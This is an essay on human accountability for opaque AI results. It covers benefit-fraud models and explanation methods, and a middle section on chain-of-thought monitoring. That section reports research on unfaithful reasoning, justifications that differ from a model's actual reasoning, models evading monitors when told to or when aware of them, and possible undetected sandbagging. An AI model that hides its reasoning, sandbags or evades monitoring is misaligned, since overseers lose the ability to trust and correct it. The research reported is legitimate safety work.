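# Human Accountability for AI Results Whose Reasoning Cannot Be Traced, and the Role of Public Participation

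## What does it take to be accountable for a result nobody can trace?

Accountability for AI results concerns who must explain and defend a decision that an AI system helped produce, who may demand the explanation, and what can happen if it is poor. The subject is difficult because most current systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some score or classify people, as a bank's credit model or a tax office's fraud detector does. Others are language models, which produce text, including legal advice, computer code and mathematical proofs. With both kinds, people can often see the input and output but not follow how the system got from one to the other, a condition researchers call *opacity*. Organisations still approve and use such results, so somebody has to answer for them.

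### A flagged benefit claim

Someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can request an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past requests. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee is not told the score or that a model made the referral. The department mixes in requests from a control group to guard against reviewer bias.

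Suppose the employee finds that the bank account on the form belongs to somebody else and declines the request. The employee can explain that to the claimant, but can't tell her why her request was picked out in the first place, and there may be nobody else in the department who can.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning system to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, with non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand, with no information on why the score was high. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer for years, which the digital rights network EDRi, in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, attributes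 to the official having no explanation to pass on. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers. Harsh recovery rules caused much of the harm, so the scandal doesn't show how much the unexplained scores caused on their own.

It matters a great deal whether a result only prompts someone to look into a case or serves as the ground for acting. In both Britain and the Netherlands, a person made the decision after the system scored a case, without knowing why the system had picked it. But the British employee has to find grounds in the file, because the referral itself proves nothing. The Dutch authorities suspended the benefits of the people the system selected, so they treated an unexplained score as a sufficient reason.

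A model can harm claimants even if it only prompts staff to look at a case. For advances the harm seems small, since the DWP puts the median delay at one day for high-risk requests that staff go on to approve. Other fraud checks have been far more harmful. Stevens's *Risky business* recounts a parliamentary debate of January 2022 in which Kate Osamor MP described constituents whose Universal Credit the department had suspended on suspicion of fraud, with little explanation, for as long as 11 months. The use of such models is also spreading. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing one that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

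### What opacity blocks

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, and complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. His narrow definition is useful because we can check whether a real arrangement has each part.

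Actors and forums are easy to identify in the benefit case. The actors are the employee, the employee's manager, the department and its most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary. The model is not an actor, because it has no duty to account to anyone and faces no consequences. A claimant can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can question the permanent secretary, and campaigners and journalists can press the department in public. Outsiders may struggle to work out which of many people did what, but large organisations have always had this problem.

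Whether the actor is obliged to come forward depends more on law and politics than on technology. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the DWP released its transparency record after years of campaigning. It did so under government guidance that has no statutory force. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, noted that someone whose freedom of information request is refused can complain and seek enforcement, but nobody has such a route when a department blanks out a field in one of these records on the same grounds.

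Opacity limits the account people can give, but less than it first appears. For Bovens, an actor has to explain their conduct, and here the conduct is human. The employee read certain documents and applied certain rules. The department chose to use a model, picked the training data, decided how risky a request must be before staff look at it, and tested the results or failed to. All of these actions can be traced, but nobody can trace why the model scored this claimant's request as it did.

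The same problem limits the forum's *questions*, but it can still ask about patterns, as the DWP's own figures show. In a 2025 fairness assessment, the department found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while staff rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. Claimants aged 35 and over were also more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less often correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. It learned this without tracing any individual score. However, it cannot run the same test on most legally protected characteristics, such as race, because it lacks the data, and a perfectly transparent model would not supply that data.

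A forum also has to know enough to word its questions correctly. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures. The advances model sends requests to staff for a payment decision, so the reply can be accurate, and the question may have been worded too narrowly to cover that model.

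*Judgement* depends more on having a standard than on being able to trace the model's reasoning. The permanent secretary told the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Selman doubts that this makes the tool proportionate. The department answers that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. A forum should ask how much fraud a random sample finds. If checks on one found fraud in 5 requests out of 100, a threefold improvement would still mean that 85 of every 100 claimants the model refers are honest.

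Opacity does not prevent *consequences*. A tribunal can still reverse the refusal, and a minister can still withdraw the model. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from simply providing information. But opacity does let the people responsible claim that nobody could have known. A later section discusses who is accountable when an approved result turns out to be wrong.

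### Accountability and its neighbours

Responsibility concerns who had a task or caused an outcome, and it can exist even if nobody asks about it. Accountability is partly a way of finding out who is responsible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves, among other things, establishing facts and assigning responsibility. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty, is one of several possible consequences. Bovens chose the broader word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without having the power to punish.

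Transparency helps a forum, but information can lie in public view without anyone having to defend it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk of child maltreatment to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The county published its methods, shared much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased, and, in Pamuk's account, officials never defended its design in a public forum that could reach the families it affected most. The reverse also happens. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, examined classified information about the advances model and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in it. That is real scrutiny without publication, although the public has to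 take the watchdog's word for it. (The finding is compatible with the higher referral rate for foreign nationals, since other details of a claim can go along with nationality.)

Trust is an attitude that people can hold without checking anything. The Dutch authorities trusted their algorithm. Pamuk worries that using transparency to build trust may reassure people who cannot evaluate what they see.

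### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources, and disclosure is a full cure for only one of them.

Some opacity comes from secrecy. Companies guard trade secrets, and public bodies fear that people will game a system they understand. The DWP withheld details in 17 fields of its record, including the model's architecture and training data, because it said they could help fraudsters. Publishing such details would end this kind of opacity at once, and sometimes outsiders uncover them themselves. Journalists whose work the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries obtained data on Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm and reconstructed it. They found that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. The IMA's visit suggests that where the fear of gaming is genuine, an organisation could show the details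 to a forum but not to the public.

Burrell's next source of opacity is lack of technical skill. Reading code and statistics takes training that most people do not have, so a claimant who receives the full program still cannot understand it, nor can most judges or managers. Disclosure helps here only if somebody can interpret what is disclosed. Pamuk points out that the interpreters then gain power themselves. They choose what to explain and what to leave out, and they often work for the firm that built the tool.

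The last source is the scale and workings of learned models. Burrell gives the example of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain a "9" as a loop with a tail, but the network does not divide the job into loops and tails. Even an expert who can inspect every number inside it cannot restate its procedure in those terms, so disclosing the model does not solve the problem. Rotterdam's algorithm, which used 315 variables according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, is an intermediate case. Outsiders could show which traits raise scores, but the particular combination that put one mother over the threshold is much harder to state as a reason.

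In practice, the sources are hard to tell apart. The DWP describes its model only as a "supervised binary classifier", a term that covers both a formula with a dozen weights, which would fit on a page, and a collection of thousands of decision trees, which nobody could follow. As long as the architecture stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the model's reasoning is untraceable or merely unpublished. When an organisation defends itself by saying its system is a black box, people should find out which is true before accepting that defence.

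### Explaining a result and justifying an action

An explanation of a result identifies what caused it. A justification, as Pamuk uses the term, defends the result by appeal to a moral, political or legal norm or standard. A result can have one without the other. "The score was high because you moved house twice this year" might correctly explain a flag, but it would not justify refusing someone money. "The account belongs to another person and the rules forbid paying into it" would justify the refusal, even if nobody discovered what caused the flag.

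Opacity can therefore weaken a justification only to the extent that the justification relies on the result. If the DWP stopped a payment *because* the score was high, the score would be part of its justification, and the department would have to defend relying on it. It could try to do so without tracing how the score was produced, by showing how often high scores are right, how much a wrong one harms the claimant, and how quickly she can correct the error.

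Pamuk proposes that public justification concentrate on the goal a system pursues, how and how well its makers trained it toward that goal, and what its use does to different groups in society, more than on individual decisions or the soundness of the decision rule. Officials can defend the goal, the training and the social effects in terms that citizens can judge, even when the link between inputs and outputs makes no intuitive sense. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* has roughly this form. It weighs the size of the fraud problem, the safeguards and the delays to claimants to judge whether the model is a "reasonable and proportionate" control. People who disagree with that judgement can dispute the reasons given for it.

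Pamuk's best evidence is the algorithm that set A-level grades in Britain after the pandemic cancelled the exams. It was not a machine-learning system, so tracing its reasoning was never the obstacle. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were marked down the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep each year's results in line with the past. The public could connect that aim to the outcome and rejected it, and two senior officials resigned. But the decision was unusually visible and angered a large group, and Pamuk concedes that justifications of this kind will not always empower people.

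A serious objection to basing accountability entirely on the system as a whole is that individuals may not learn why they were treated as they were. The Dutch parents wanted to know what *they* had done wrong, and even a good defence of the overall policy would not have told them. Pamuk knowingly disagrees here with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who holds that the right to explanation belongs to individuals. The benefit case suggests a way to combine the two views. The department owes a claimant a justification of what it did to her, based on facts she can dispute, and the more a score has replaced such facts, the stronger her claim to have the score itself explained. A later section covers what the law lets her demand.

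### People in the loop

A DWP spokesperson told Trendall that "real people always make the final call". This is usually called a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI result before it takes effect. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, contrasts it with automated decisions that involve no human input, but other arrangements fall between the two. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. Oversight is weaker still when a person checks only a sample of past decisions, or checks them only when somebody complains.

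Even the strict form can be partial. The DWP compares its delays with those for requests that it approves automatically, so a person is responsible for the refusals but not for every approval. That division seems sensible, given how a wrong refusal can harm a claimant, but much of the selection of whom staff check still depends on the model. The strict form can also exist in name only, as it did when Dutch civil servants had to review a suspicion without knowing anything about its basis. Telling these arrangements apart requires knowing what the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can say no, and what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A separate section covers the evidence on how well reviewers catch errors.

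The facts about a system can take years to come out. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes how the campaign group and a coalition of disabled people spent three years investigating another DWP system. They learned that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. The legal challenge they had planned did not go ahead, and Foxglove's remaining complaint was that the department could have published all this at the start.

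Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, object to human-in-the-loop review even when it works as designed. They argue that a single reviewer inside the institution is often too far removed to recognise harm and without the mandate to challenge it. They want "communities in the loop", with the power to pause a system. They are describing their own programme, and its results are not yet complete.

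Their proposal is a *participatory process*, a procedure that gives affected people or citizens a part in decisions about a system. Many such processes rely on *deliberation*, in which people exchange reasons and may change their views before reaching a judgement. A *mini-public* is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Bovens would class most of this as participation rather than accountability, because people give their views before a decision is made, whereas accountability examines what an actor has already done. But a mini-public that examined the advances model after a year of use could be a forum in his sense if the department had to appear before it, answer its questions and face some consequence for answering badly.

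## How much of a model's reasoning can people see?

The DWP's fraud model returns only a probability, but a language model often seems to give reasons for its answer. When asked whether a tenant may withhold rent, for example, it may write several paragraphs of working before it answers. If that working accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, an official who relied on the answer could give the working to the tenant or a court, and opacity would be a much smaller problem for language models than for fraud scores. Researchers have been testing for several years whether the working is accurate. They have found it more useful for spotting misconduct than for explaining a particular answer, and with some recent models it reveals less than it used to.

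### Weights and written working

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers using *weights*, the values set during training. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call one trip through the layers a *forward pass*.

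Large models have billions of weights, and no programmer gave any of them a meaning. Training adjusts them in tiny steps to improve the model's predictions, whether or not a person could follow the result. Somebody can point to the weight for missed payments in a credit formula with a dozen weights, but in a language model, whatever corresponds to the idea that missed payments matter involves a vast number of weights, many of which also contribute to answers about cooking or French grammar. Burrell described this opacity of scale, and publishing the weights would not remove it.

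A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as working steps before its answer. Developers train models to write long ones because this improves results on hard problems. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in a single forward pass, but later passes can use the intermediate results it has written down, much as people do long multiplication on paper. The text is therefore part of the computation when a problem is long enough.

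A model's written chain of thought shows only part of its reasoning. Every token comes from a forward pass that nobody can read, and nothing guarantees that the words describe what happened there. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The prompt may already have fixed the answer, so the text only rationalises it. The model may need the extra forward passes that writing provides, while the words do not reflect the calculation. Or the exact choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss.

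### The hint experiments

Researchers cannot read a model's computation directly, so they usually change something in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples followed by a new question. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The chains of thought hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

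Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that developers had trained to reason at length. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had very probably caused the switch, and counted how many of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint. The share was often below 20%.

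The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes tests of the same kind. On one set of health questions, material that the testers added shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers did cite the added material more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's system cards also report some unfaithful reasoning in every recent model, although less in the more powerful ones. They also cite an outside evaluation of 18 leading models, in which Mayne and colleagues concluded that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. So a chain of thought can provide information about a model and still leave out what decided a particular case.

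A hint test can reveal that a chain of thought left out an influence, but passing the test doesn't prove that the chain of thought is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave an open model, DeepSeek-14B, 398 questions with an added claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. The model chose the endorsed option 112 times. On a question about Pope Urban II's words about Jerusalem, it changed its answer from pilgrimage to trade routes when the suggestion was attributed to a "Stanford professor", but not when it was presented as the user's own view. In a small set of cases that the researchers studied closely, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert. This is far higher than the shares Chen's team found, but the models and the selection of cases differ, so it doesn't show that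 models have improved. A mention is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a chain of thought might bring up the professor, describe an independent check of the facts, and still misrepresent what changed the answer.

### Visible, faithful, monitorable

Li and colleagues distinguish several claims about chains of thought that defenders and critics often confuse. Reasoning is *visible* if an observer can see some version of it, accurate or not. It is *faithful* if the model's internal state encodes the stated step and that encoding helps to cause the output. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a monitor, either a person or another model, detects it in new cases more accurately than a crude baseline would. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends on who or what is doing the monitoring.

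Their two case studies show that these properties do not always occur together. In one, three open models analysed computer code for security flaws. Altering the part of DeepSeek-14B's internal state associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdicts more often than random alterations did, which is some evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury graded DeepSeek-14B's work accurately 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have been accurate 53% of the time. Across the work of all three open models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

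For instance, it accepted an argument that stray null characters would make a program write past the end of its reserved memory. The argument was coherent but wrong, because the functions involved all stop at the same character. Two human graders working from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not hopeless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would probably make better jurors. But the failure shows that an organisation can have the reasoning, and even the right answer, without noticing that the reasoning is bad.

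In the other case study, which used expert hints, the monitor was GPT-5.4. It received the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, and correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The chain of thought therefore added no measurable benefit, and the monitor's success doesn't show whether the chain of thought was faithful.

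Li and colleagues imagine a university that audits a tutoring assistant on this evidence. The university could use the monitor to flag answers that a false appeal to authority has swayed, at least in similar cases. It could not justify showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. The same goes for the official with the tenant's question. Scanning chains of thought for signs of trouble requires only that they reveal the trouble often enough to be useful. Presenting one to an affected person as *the reason* requires faithfulness in that very case, and no current test establishes that. (Whether such text helps people to judge a result is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

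### What developers disclosed in 2026

Monitoring matters most for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. An investigator who sees only an agent's actions often can't tell a deliberate violation from an honest mistake, but the agent's written reasoning can help show which it was.

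Researchers never assumed that this would last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, already called it a "new and fragile opportunity". Davies and Bearman make the fragility concrete by listing five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. It is in readable human language.
3. It is faithful.
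4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions alone.

At the end of 2025, the prospects for monitoring models' reasoning looked fairly good. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading chains of thought could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, it released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also included this finding among the seven main points of its *Safety overview* (2026), the short public statement that accompanied the release.

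Most of the drop occurred because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can write less because it depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how difficult a mathematics problem the models could solve without any written working, measuring difficulty in minutes. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems of about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate on problems of under 4 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though people could generally follow it.

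Newer models also show greater *controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as writing it all in lowercase. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can shape its chain of thought on request could in principle shape it to mislead. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra did so more often than its predecessor, and in some tests just learning of the monitor made its chain of thought less revealing. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better than those that read only the chain of thought.

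OpenAI released the model anyway. It pointed out that the evidence that Astra evades monitoring came largely from tests in which the model was asked to do so, and that Astra respects safety and security restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points are fair, but the second relies on evaluations that are less trustworthy because the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch the model secretly underperforming in a test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested a nearly final version, found little misbehaviour. But the model wrote so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not treat this result as substantial evidence either way.

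Davies and Bearman audited disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that the other leading developers reported milder versions of the same trend. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models and reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for an earlier version. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but judged its chain of thought legible and informative and its controllability no higher than before. Outsiders can't use these reports to rank the three companies, because each measures different things in different ways. No company reports on all five conditions, but each condition is covered by at least one company.

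OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two imperfect proxies for monitorability, controllability and the ability to solve problems without written working. Models that start out better at predicting text can do more without writing anything down, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Press reports have suggested that Astra uses such an architecture, running its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word, but OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. Controllability can rise with *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards successful results, and with training on model-written data. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

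This is worrying because these are mostly the ordinary ways of improving a model, so a company can end up with an unreadable model without wanting one. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence linking better text prediction to less need for written reasoning. AISI's researchers see the same trend across the models they test before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

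### Tasks that cannot be done without writing

There is also a good argument that complex reasoning stays visible. If a problem is too big for the forward passes alone, the model has to write its intermediate steps somewhere, and a monitor can read them. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem hard enough to require written working. Astra solved many of the problems, but a monitor that could see both its chain of thought and its actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In several of its other tests, most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when their chains of thought were similar in length.

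This argument is reassuring about elaborate schemes, which presumably need a lot of planning. It is less reassuring about simple misconduct, and what a model can do without written reasoning varies by model. Astra may not need to write out its steps for a problem where GPT-5.6 Sol did. The argument also doesn't help much with the official's question about the tenant. A biased answer to a short legal question may require no written reasoning, so the model could produce the bias in a forward pass and the respectable argument afterwards.

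Training might also reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor in the training. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, which had become less monitorable through earlier training. It is still unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra, and how much, if at all, it would reduce the model's abilities. Developers can't just penalise suspicious content in chains of thought, because that can teach a model to leave the content out without changing its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes helps as well, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the gains depend heavily on the training data, especially its diversity.

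### Who gets to read it

Most people who use or answer for a model's results never see its raw chain of thought. Some companies return it encrypted, and others replace it with a summary, because competitors could train their own models on the raw text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a summary can drop the hesitations and corrections that would have shown a reader how shaky an answer was, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were in AISI's tests of Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

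People can still read the justification a model gives in its answer, but this can differ from the reasoning that came before it. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without an agreed right answer. They separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification presented with it. A judge model then classified each text by its main type of argument, using standard types from the philosophy of argumentation, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, which left eight models to compare. The justification and the reasoning used different main types of argument on 20.5% of the dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate, and 42% for Llama 3.3, the highest.

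Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts but about 16% of the justifications. In a typical case, a model might weigh loyalty against honesty in its reasoning, then tell the user mainly about who would get hurt. Henselmans and colleagues suspect that models recast an argument into whatever form is easiest to defend briefly to a reader.

I would not read these percentages as a rate of dishonesty. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did all the sorting, and some mismatches are probably borderline texts that contain two arguments. For two of the eight models, the "reasoning" was only a summary. People also sometimes make a decision for one reason and defend it with another.

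The finding still poses a problem for accountability, because questioning a model may not reveal the difference between its reasoning and the justification it presents. The researchers also asked the models critical questions about their own arguments, and most models defended them well. They could defend the justification they had presented almost as well as the reasoning that preceded it, even though the two often rested on different grounds. A forum that cross-examines a model and gets good answers therefore learns something useful, that the position is defensible, but not whether the model's output depended on the grounds it gave.

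Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to raw chains of thought and relevant architectural details. Several companies have already shared the raw chains of thought of internal models, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, as with the watchdog that inspected the DWP's model, but someone outside the company would have examined the model. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. That seems right for agents that act unsupervised, because investigators could establish what an agent did and still not know whether it was an error. Monitoring matters less when an official checks and adopts a single answer, since the official still has to justify the decision on other grounds.

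### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to study a model's computation directly, without relying on the model's own account. One common tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise from the model's internal numbers whether some idea is present. Another method is to alter those numbers and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues used both, and their findings give a fair idea of how much such methods can establish about a single AI result.

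Their probes recognised the stated steps of the security analyses with high accuracy, but a program that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have picked up what the model had just read. The alterations gave stronger evidence. Removing the signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This modest difference links the signal to the verdicts as a group, but most of what produced any one verdict remains unexplained. The expert hints clearly changed the answers, but seven tests failed to find a compact place in the model where this happened. The influence may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

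The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had full access to the models' weights and many similar cases to compare. A deployer that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot run such tests. Even with full access, researchers can at best show that a particular internal signal affected an answer. They can't yet identify everything that influenced the answer, or rule out a claimant's nationality. To find out whether nationality affected one answer, an investigator would do better to use the method of the hint experiments, changing only the nationality in the file and running the model again enough times to separate a real difference from chance.

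## Do explanations help people judge AI results?

People who can't trace a model's reasoning can still ask for a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the result produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. Developers hope these explanations will help people decide when to follow a model and when to overrule it. In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI result, including a wrong one. They help more when they give the reader something to check.

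### One refused loan

Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and three points for every year in their current job, and takes off two points for every £1,000 of debt. It lends to anyone who reaches 30 points. Amina earns £30,000, started her job a year ago and owes £5,000. She scores 30 + 3 − 10 = 23, so the bank refuses her a loan.

*Feature attribution* divides a result among its inputs by comparing the case with a *baseline*. Suppose the average applicant earns £32,000, has six years in the job and owes £4,000, and so scores 42 points. Amina scores 19 points lower. Her income accounts for 2 of those points, her debt for 2 and her short time in the job for 15. By this explanation, the bank refused her because she is new in her job.

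A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Amina is 7 points short. She would have closed the gap exactly by owing £3,500 less, earning £7,000 more, or having been in her job two years and four months longer. If the bank reports the change she could make soonest, it will probably tell her that she would have been approved if she had owed only £1,500, which makes her debt seem to be the reason she was refused.

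Both explanations are correct. The attribution shows how Amina differs from the average applicant, and the counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan. Attribution alone can also give different answers, depending on the baseline she is compared with. If the bank compares her with a successful applicant who is also a year into the job, earns £38,000 and owes £1,000, the gap is 16 points, split equally between income and debt, and time in the job contributes nothing. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a relevant input can look irrelevant under another baseline. A bank could therefore choose whichever correct explanation suits it best.

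Nobody can read the points off an opaque model's formula, so attribution methods have to estimate them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families. Some methods delete or replace an input and measure how much the result changes. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around the case being explained. Shapley methods average what an input adds across different combinations of the other inputs.

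The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose a second bank deducts 10 points from people who are both new in their job and heavily in debt. If someone who is neither acquires these traits one at a time, the first leaves the score unchanged and the second lowers it by 10 points, regardless of the order. A Shapley method averages over both orders and assigns 5 points to each trait, but paying off the debt alone would restore all 10.

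*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six popular explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into this in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we should not expect them to agree. That does not help Amina much, because she would get one explanation and might never learn what the bank had compared her with.

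A language model can also write its own rationale, such as "your recent change of job makes your future income uncertain". This is easier to read than a list of points, but it may not match the computation behind the result, as the previous section explained. Sun separates faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches that computation, from whether people find it understandable and whether it helps them do anything. The experiments below examine whether explanations help.

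### More trust, deserved or not

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores. Letting the AI decide alone would have produced even higher scores.

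Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument. People assisted by the AI did better than the AI alone or unassisted people, but explanations added no significant benefit. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with highlights supporting the recommended answer.

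Those averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting wrong AI results is called *overreliance*. Poor machine-written explanations can't be the only cause, because people wrote the explanations for the logic questions. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

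Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people consider how much effort it takes to check an AI's explanation. If checking takes as long as doing the task, they may as well trust the AI. The researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

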